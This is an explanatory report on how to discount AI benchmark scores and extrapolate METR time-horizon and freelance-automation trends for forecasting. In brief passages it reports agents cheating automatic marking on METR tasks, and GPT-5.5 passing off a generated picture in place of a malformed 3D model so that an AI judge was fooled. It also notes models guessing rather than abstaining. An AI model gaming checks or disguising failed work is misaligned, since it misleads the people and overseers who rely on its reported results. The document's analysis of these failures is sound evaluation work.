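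The company Cognition built FrontierCode, a benchmark that measures whether maintainers would accept code written by AI models. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each, and defined what counts as "mergeable" in those projects. Cognition grades the code with both tests and written criteria, and says FrontierCode wrongly passes bad work 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each score is a weighted mark averaged over five runs, and that any blocking fault reduces a run's mark to zero. The score is therefore not the share of changes that are fit to merge, which Cognition publishes separately as a pass rate.

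In October 2026, LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first of 18 models, with 54.6% on the 100 hardest of the benchmark's 150 tasks. The lowest-ranked model scored 31.8%. Leading models were already solving about 80% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks by early 2026. FrontierCode's stricter marking explains only part of the difference, because its tasks are also harder. Scores are rising quickly. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that the previous Opus model scored around 10% on FrontierCode's hardest subset and Claude Fable 5 about 30%. A discount that METR measured on 2025 models could easily be out of date by 2027.

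### Averages and consistency

A firm that uses a model every day needs to know how often the model fails at work it can usually do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and from these answers the paper estimated the chance that a model would be right all 16 times if it tried each variant in a group four times.

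The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered 86% correctly on all 16 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a single-try average of 96.9% would give only about 60% (0.969^16). The measured figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. A small single-try gap between models can still become a large one over 16 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on all 16 (63.0% against 92.4%). Refusals to answer account for 4.4 points of that gap.

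Across the 18 models tested, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. A company can find the consistent failures in a short trial and give those tasks to people. Occasional failures are more expensive because they can turn up in any piece of work, and someone has to keep checking all of it.

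About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its 16-attempt score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. If a firm's reports depend on scanned tables and charts, forecasters shouldn't assume that more test-time compute will fix misreadings.

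Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed it, so the exam is a collection of known weak spots and these figures are not error rates for ordinary easy work. Four people also answered the original question in each group, and all four were right on only 86 of the 136 (63%), even though the researchers had already removed any question that fewer than three of the four could answer. GPT-6.2 Astra, by comparison, had a 97.5% average chance of getting all four attempts at the same question right. Four strangers working quickly aren't equivalent to one careful employee, but the exam doesn't show that models are less reliable than the people they would replace.

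People were most accurate on the vision questions and least accurate on mathematics and logic, while the models showed the opposite pattern. A human checker might therefore catch many of a model's visual errors in seconds, which would reduce the time needed to check that kind of work.

### Guessing

Most benchmarks give zero for a wrong answer and for no answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. In ordinary work, a wrong answer is usually worse than no answer because someone may act on it. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

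Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 factual questions correctly. Of the other 40, one model guesses wrongly on 59% and the other on 4%, and they leave the rest unanswered. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would give both models the same score. The frequent guesser gives about 84 answers, 24 of them wrong, and the cautious model gives about 62, 2 of them wrong. An analyst who checks everything has to find 40 answers herself with either model, but she has 22 more answers to check with the frequent guesser. If she checks nothing, about 24 errors go into her reports instead of 2.

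A model can also warn users by expressing doubt. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures they examined, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Hedging saves checking time only if a model does it less often when it is right, and the study didn't measure hedging in correct answers, so it doesn't show whether doubt is a useful signal.

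### When tests understate a model

Automatic tests also fail some good work. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject working solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI explains elsewhere that the tests in open-source projects are often too strict for grading models because developers wrote them to confirm one specific change. A model that fixes the problem in another way can fail them.

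METR found that tests rejected valid solutions far less often. The maintainers in its study reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one problem. The two results are compatible, since a flawed test doesn't change the result for a solution that is wrong anyway. As models get better, a larger share of their failures on such a benchmark will come from flawed tests, and the score will understate their ability more.

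A poor scaffold can have a larger effect. In February 2026 Epoch AI improved the scaffold, environments and token limits it used for this benchmark, and scores rose significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that much of the practical progress in coding during 2025 came from scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR missed this progress because it didn't test models in them. This argument is hard to dismiss because GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning.

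It doesn't explain every poor result, though. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold OpenAI built for its models, and saw nearly all the same failures. The two original runs had ended with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. Better models might help, since the agents in that study were a generation behind by the autumn.

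### Deciding how far to discount a score

A forecaster can work through these questions for any given score:

1. Which parts of the job does the benchmark leave out? If the job includes choosing the question, reading images or deciding when the work is good enough, forecast those parts separately.
2. Who graded the work? If only software did, look for a study in which people reviewed similar work.
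3. How well do people do under the same grading? A model that satisfies reviewers 60% of the time may be close to human performance if they accept only 68% of human work.
4. How did the designers choose the tasks? If they kept only those that models had failed, ordinary tasks will be easier.
5. How many times did the model attempt each task? Look for the share of tasks it got right every time, and for whether its failures were predictable.
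6. Did a wrong answer cost more than a blank? If not, find out how often the model guesses.
7. Does the setup match the one the firm would buy? A higher effort setting or a better scaffold makes the score too high for the firm's purposes, and a basic scaffold or a tight token limit makes it too low.
8. How old is the evidence behind the discount? Human reviews of 2025 models probably overstate the faults of current ones.

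Suppose a software firm reads that a new model passes 80% of an automatically graded coding benchmark, and wants to know what share of the model's small fixes to the firm's own code its reviewers would accept without revision. In METR's unadjusted result, maintainers accepted between a third and a half as many changes as passed the tests, which implies 27% to 40% for the new model. The new model probably writes cleaner code than those in METR's study, and flawed tests may have rejected some of its correct solutions, so the firm might set an 80% range of 30% to 70%. It then tries the model on 40 consecutive fixes, mixes in some written by its own staff, and doesn't tell the reviewers which are which. If they accept 24 of the model's 40, the estimate becomes 60%, with an 80% range of about 50% to 70%.

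## Extrapolating capability from the length of tasks

Discounting a score helps only with the models a firm can buy today. Forecasting what next year's models will do requires a measure that can keep rising, and a benchmark score stops at 100%. METR's time horizon, measured in hours of human work, has no such limit, and it has grown steadily enough to become the best-known trend line in AI forecasting.

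### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as quickly as they can. Most tasks get about four attempts. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in 2, 3 and 4 hours and a fourth fails, the length is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 4, or about 2.9 hours.

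METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these people generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and that they start with no knowledge of the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

The model then makes six attempts at each task in a scaffold, within limits on tokens and time, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits an S-curve to the results:

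ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the model's probability of success and t is the task's length. A more capable model has a higher α. The log-odds of success fall by the slope β each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The log-odds are then zero, so the horizon is 2^(α ÷ β).

The hours in a time horizon describe only how hard a task is, though people often read them as the length of time a model can work unattended. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault.

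A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks close to its horizon in length. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Horizons for more reliable work

Few firms would accept a 50% failure rate without checking everything. The fitted curve also gives the task length for any other success rate q:

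length at q = 50% horizon × 2^(−ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) ÷ β)

Take a model with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. For 80% success, ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) is 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings. Halving 16 hours 2.3 times leaves about 3.2 hours. For 99% success the same steps give 7.7 doublings, which leaves about 5 minutes. The slope matters a great deal:

| Success rate | Slope 0.4 | Slope 0.6 | Slope 0.8 |
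|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 1.3 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 5 minutes | 18 minutes |

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. A 99% figure calculated from the curve, like the 5 minutes here, is therefore a guess about the curve's tail. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar.

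### The record since 2025

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed people on two collections of research and software tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter tasks. The best model then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of a little under an hour, and the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would have meant that the doubling time was shrinking.

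METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 (interval 107 to 161) for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. Since 2019 as a whole, it stayed at about 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. Some press accounts, such as Newsroom America's, give the original doubling time as four months, which is closer to the later estimate for models since 2023.

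| Model | 50% horizon | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | Cotra |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which explains that the intervals were growing because models could do nearly all the tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model succeeds at almost every task in a test, its horizon is beyond the longest tasks, and the curve gives little idea how far.

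The November 2026 update from Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including the judgement tasks on which models still do worse than people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the leading horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier record, since growth from 5.3 hours in November 2025 to 40 hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was in use, is 2.9 doublings in ten months, or one every 3.4 months.

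### What the growth rate does to a forecast

If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it is today's horizon multiplied by 2^(m ÷ d). Starting from 16 hours, a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 52 hours after one year and 170 hours after two. A 3.6-month doubling time gives about 160 hours after one year and 1,600 hours after two. The two-year horizons are equivalent to about a month of full-time work in the first case and most of a year in the second.

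The interval for the growth rate since 2023 is narrower than that, but forecasts still differ widely across it. A task length of 16 hours would grow to 77 hours within a year if it doubled every 161 days, and to 170 hours if it doubled every 107 days.

An error in the estimate of today's horizon affects a forecast less than an error in the growth rate. If the true horizon is half the published one, every forecast date slips by one doubling time. The effect of an error in the growth rate grows with each doubling. Going from 16 hours to a 2,000-hour working year takes seven doublings, which is about two years at 3.6 months each and about four years at seven months each.

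### How solid the estimates are

The longest tasks have the least evidence for how long they take humans. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Across the whole set, 29% of tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

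METR warns readers to take the error bars literally. Before the January revision, it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that only 14 tasks fell within the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could move a model's horizon a lot. Many of those tasks were security puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which developers have commercial reasons to train for. The horizon may therefore grow faster than models' ability at work that no developer has targeted.

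ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. METR's method discards failed human attempts, and counting them raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all tasks alike changes every model's horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate the same. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress.

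The slope of the trend line could be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then appear shorter than they are for a typical professional, and newer models' horizons would be too low relative to older models'. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Cheating is a bigger problem than any of these. Agents sometimes find a way to pass the automatic marking without doing the task, so METR flags suspicious runs and has people review them. The estimated horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11 hours if cheating runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. That gap is 4.6 doublings, or about 17 months of progress at the current rate.

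One reason to count a run as a failure when the model cheats is that a faked result is worthless to a firm. But the model might have done the task properly if the shortcut had been closed, so the low figure this produces may understate its ability. The low figure is still the better starting point for a forecast of useful work, unless the firm can reliably prevent shortcuts.

Nguyen and Fithian tested another assumption, that the log-odds of success change linearly with log task length. They re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the models. A fuller version also estimated a separate difficulty for each task and allowed for similarities among tasks in the same family. Both flexible versions predicted held-out results better than the straight line did.

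The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly more difficult for an AI. Elsewhere it was close to straight. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This affects the calculation for reliable work, because the example's 5-minute figure for 99% success falls inside the flat region. On the straight-line curve, the same model would succeed on 99.5% of 2-minute tasks and 95% of 30-minute tasks. If those tasks are nearly equally difficult, the two rates should be almost the same, and the length at which success drops below 99% is unknown.

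The flat region might also explain the fast growth between 2023 and early 2025, when leading models crossed it, but it can't explain the growth since then. Time horizons rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months, and all of that growth was above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

### A second trend: the Epoch Capabilities Index

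The time horizon depends mostly on software tasks from one organisation, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index uses benchmarks from many sources. Epoch AI designed the index because a single benchmark can't usefully compare models when their scores are all near the bottom or all near the top.

The index treats each score as the result of two hidden numbers, the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates these numbers for all models and benchmarks together. Suppose model A scores 90% on an old benchmark and 10% on a new one, while model B was tested only on the new one and scores 50%. Because A was tested on both, the calculation can rank B above models tested only on the old benchmark. A chain of such overlaps can make models released years apart comparable.

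Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's method belongs to the same statistical family. METR ties difficulty to human time, so its results have meaning outside the test. Epoch AI drops that link to include benchmarks for which nobody has timed people, so a score of 166 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put the index at 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 and listed GPT-6 Astra at 169. Old scores can change like this when new results enter a joint estimate. At the trend of 14 points a year, GPT-6 Astra's three-point rise equals about two and a half months of progress, so small gaps between models shouldn't influence a forecast much.

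If the index rises 14 points a year from 174, it will reach 188 in November 2027. Converting that score into hours depends on how quickly horizons double, which is uncertain. At 14 points a year, a doubling corresponds to about 4 points if horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 8 if they double every seven months.

The average also hides differences between fields. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on a mathematics version of the index, but 164 on a software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work, either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the two models at the top of the index met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on its own tasks. The index is most useful as a check on the time horizon. If only one of the two trends changes slope, the cause may be METR's tasks or Epoch AI's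 choice of benchmarks.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Part of the growth in task length since 2024 came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning that developers can make only once. Reinforcement learning started as a small share of training compute, so they could increase it very quickly without spending much more overall. If it takes 2% of a company's training compute, raising it tenfold adds 18% to the total. Once it takes half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Spending on reinforcement learning can then grow only about as fast as the company's whole compute budget. If the one-time increase produced most of the faster growth, doubling times should drift back towards seven months.

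Longer tasks also make this kind of training less efficient. In DeepSeek's method, each attempt receives a single score regardless of length, so a million-token attempt gives the model about as much feedback as a 10,000-token one but takes at least a hundred times as much computation to generate. The model must also succeed on some attempts to learn anything, and developers must build long tasks whose results a program can check. They can reduce the problem by rewarding intermediate steps or by relying on skills learned in short tasks to carry over to long ones.

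The cost of running the model could become a limit even if ability keeps growing. METR checks that a model had enough tokens to do its tasks, so the horizon measures what a model can do with a generous budget and doesn't measure cost. In an example with invented prices, if an attempt at a 16-hour task costs $50 and succeeds half the time, each success costs $100, compared with $960 for a person at $60 an hour. If the cost of an attempt grows in proportion to task length and the success rate stays the same, a success on a 160-hour task costs $1,000, compared with $9,600 for a person. If the cost grows with the square of the length, a success costs $10,000, which is more than the person costs even before paying someone to check which attempts worked. Real prices per token have tended to fall, but a forecast of adoption needs a cost limit alongside the horizon.

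By November 2026 neither limit had visibly slowed the growth of the leading horizon. This is only modestly reassuring, because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve, since with data from only the early part, small differences between measurements lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Evidence of acceleration

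If AI does a growing share of AI research, progress could speed up instead. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview staff.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

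The published case for acceleration rests largely on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, on which progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration. The finding also depends on which models an analyst includes. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but says the unreleased models rule this out.

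Outsiders can't check the strongest part of the argument. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still state its overall conclusions freely and list what was missing. It acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster can reasonably give the assessment considerable weight as the opinion of experts who saw the data, but can't use that data in a model or test whether another analyst would interpret it the same way.

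*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the proposed feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson finds the first link much stronger than he had thought. On the second, a doubling of speed without a shortage of compute rules out the view that such shortages limit progress immediately, but they could still do so later, because researchers need computers to run experiments. The third link also looks a little stronger, since part of the recent gain came from progress being easier, for example through reinforcement learning. To the extent that this explains the acceleration, its source may soon run out.

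The other new evidence is the sevenfold speed-up in pretraining since early 2026, which METR's researchers calculated from OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict the company's own code. Standard scaling laws predict that progress slows when a company increases its compute at a steady rate. They describe error as a power of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute removes a constant fraction of the remaining error. If that fraction is 11%, an error of 1.00 falls to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.70, and the drops shrink from 0.11 to 0.10 to 0.09. A sevenfold speed-up therefore implies better training methods, better data or much faster growth in compute, and only the first two would show that research had become more productive.

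These results are stronger evidence against a slowdown than for a lasting acceleration. They make it less likely that progress will slow when spending on reinforcement learning reaches its limit, because that training achieves more when it starts from a better base model. But the data cover only one company, one kind of text and less than a year of the faster rate, and there is no known way to convert a fall in prediction error into hours of work.

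The time-horizon record doesn't show the growth rate doubling in 2026 either. The doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days (2.9 months) in the January estimate, compared with 3.6 months in November's. The two estimates use different sets of tasks and perhaps different periods, so the comparison is rough. Still, halving the 3.6-month doubling time because of METR's assessment probably counts some of the same acceleration twice.

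Small changes in such assumptions have large effects on forecasts. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a simple model, summarised in METR's *Notes*, that predicted 99% automation of AI research in around 2032. In November Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027.

### Choosing a growth rate

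For the coming year, the recent trend deserves the most weight, because it has continued through all of 2026 and the known reasons for change could either speed it up or slow it down. If task length starts at 40 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 400 hours after a year. A return to seven months gives about 130 hours, and a faster doubling time of 2.9 months gives about 700. A reasonable 80% range is therefore roughly 130 to 700 hours. Over two years, the same doubling times give about 430 to 12,000 hours, a range too wide to be useful for planning.

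These hours refer to self-contained tasks with automatic marking, mostly in software. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from very different levels, so a forecaster could assume a lower starting level and keep the same growth rate. Naam disputes that the growth rate carries over to work inside companies. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that agents could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Four months at one company is a short record, but it is a reason to use a slower rate for real projects than for benchmark tasks. On some paid freelance projects, the length of the job doesn't predict success at all, so the method can't be used for them.

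Someone must also be able to test a forecast of this kind. If the leading 50% horizon reaches 400 hours, METR will need many tasks that take a professional ten weeks, along with measurements of how long people take to complete them. At a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 80 hours, so a forecast of that horizon is more likely to have a clear result. An 80% success rate is also closer to the reliability a firm would pay for.

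## Reading tests built from paid professional work

Several groups have built tests from professional work so that forecasters don't have to guess how benchmark scores carry over to it. In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, but 4% on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects. By July, the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen to 15.8%. To use these numbers, a forecaster has to know what each one is a percentage of and who graded the work.

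### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of the projects in *Remote Labor Index* from freelancers on Upwork, paying an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They recruited 358 freelancers, collected 550 projects and kept 240 after several rounds of review. Each project contains the client's brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered, such as a 3D model, a floor plan, an animated advertisement, an edited soundtrack or a web application. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

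The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, physical work, and work whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out back-end programming, because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a web viewer. Current models are good at programming, so leaving out back-end work probably makes the score lower than it would be for freelance work as a whole, though leaving out client contact probably makes it higher.

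An agent receives the brief and the files and must deliver the finished work without asking questions. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could meet every listed requirement and still fall short of professional standards.

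The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of their reliability than it seems, because almost all the work was bad. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, though they also audited every deliverable marked as a success.

In the first round, the evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next. A person would notice such faults by looking at the video or pictures, which the agents did badly or not at all. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and code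 for interactive charts.

Manus, the best agent in the first round, completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects made up only 1.2% of what clients had paid for the whole set ($1,720 of $143,991). A forecaster who treats an automation rate as a share of spending could be wrong by a factor of two.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page lists the results. The number of projects in the last column follows from each percentage:

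| Agent | Reported | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | by February 2026 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

Some accounts give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, first reported in *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index. Anthropic suspended access to the model in June 2026 after a US government directive. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could judge only 218 of the 240 projects before then. The initial and final percentages fit 35 successes out of 218 and 38 out of 240, so Fable 5 apparently succeeded on 3 of the remaining 22 projects. If it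 had failed all 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals for these rates. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% intervals would be about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and 1% to 5% for Manus. So the increase is real, but its speed is uncertain. The July results also predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the leading models of November.

The increase reflects a better test setup as well as better models. In the first round, agents had $30 and one hour per project, and their computers had little of the relevant software. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, judged that results under those conditions probably understated what the models could do. In the July setup, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours,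 more than 30 professional applications, a graphics processor where the project needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, each with an added tool for operating graphical programs.

The July setup also included a worker-critic loop. One agent does the project, and a second opens the files, takes screenshots, checks them against the brief and reports faults as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work, and the two repeat this until the critic approves the work or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety added the loop because agents tend to overrate their own work. It found that the loop improved results but doesn't say by how much.

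No model on the leaderboard has a score under both the old and the new setup, so we can only put bounds on the setup's effect. Fable 5 scored 1.9 times as high as Opus 4.8 in the same scaffold. Fable 5 had a larger budget, but this was meant to offset its higher price per token, so most of the difference probably comes from the model. The doubling from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 reflects both a better model and a better setup. If the setup caused the entire doubling, better models would account for a rise from 2.5% to about 8%, and the setup for the rest of the increase. The extra time and software alone probably produced less than a doubling, because the testers had already made large improvements of this kind before they evaluated Opus 4.5, which scored only 3.75%.

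The gain from the setup is useful because a company can use a critic loop too, but a forecaster shouldn't expect it to recur every eight months. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter calls the trend exponential. The rate grew 6.3-fold in about eight months, and the same growth again would take it to 100% in March 2027. Extrapolating the log-odds instead, which keeps the rate below 100%, gives 58%. If the better setup doubled the odds as a one-time gain, the log-odds forecast falls to 41%. All three calculations start from six successes, so a sensible 80% range for March 2027 might be 25% to 65%.

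The larger budgets also affect the cost per success. If every Fable 5 run had used its full $150, the 240 attempts would have cost $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 successes, which is more than the average cost of having a person do a project. Actual spending was lower because the Center for AI Safety set the limit high enough that most runs wouldn't reach it. Even so, any comparison with a freelancer's fee should include the cost of failed attempts. The index's "autoflation" measure leaves it out. It measures how much the cost of the whole set would fall if each project went to the cheapest method that worked, which assumes the buyer knows in advance which method that is.

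### Why an AI judge was too generous

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge. This agent opens both the AI's work and the professional's, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted its threshold until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, in line with the human evaluators' 3.3%. They then used it on two newer models:

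| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge's ranking of the models still matched the human results closely (rank correlation 0.90). The judge can therefore help a developer see which of two models is better, but a forecaster can't rely on it to estimate how much work clients would accept.

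The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the judge's difficulty operating professional software, a weakness it shares with the models it grades. One project asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's 3D model was malformed, so it used an image generator to produce an attractive picture instead. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have seen the problem, but a judge that can't reliably operate the program can evaluate only the picture.

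The critic loop may also have contributed. The newer models had revised their work until an AI critic accepted it, which would tend to remove the faults an AI judge detects and leave the ones that only people notice. The published comparison doesn't separate this effect from the judge's trouble with software. Dividing the next model's automated score by 2.5 would be unsafe, because the judge's error grew from almost nothing to more than twofold in one generation of models.

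AI graders may do better when a task has definite factual answers. But the Center for AI Safety notes that even GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

### Longer projects were not harder

The Center for AI Safety also grouped the projects by how long the professionals had taken. The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer, so METR's time-horizon method fits these projects poorly.

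Applying it anyway would produce a large error. METR's estimate of 16 hours or more for an early Claude Mythos Preview, a close relative of Fable 5, would imply better than even odds of success on a project of median length (11.5 hours), but Fable 5 succeeded on fewer than one project in six.

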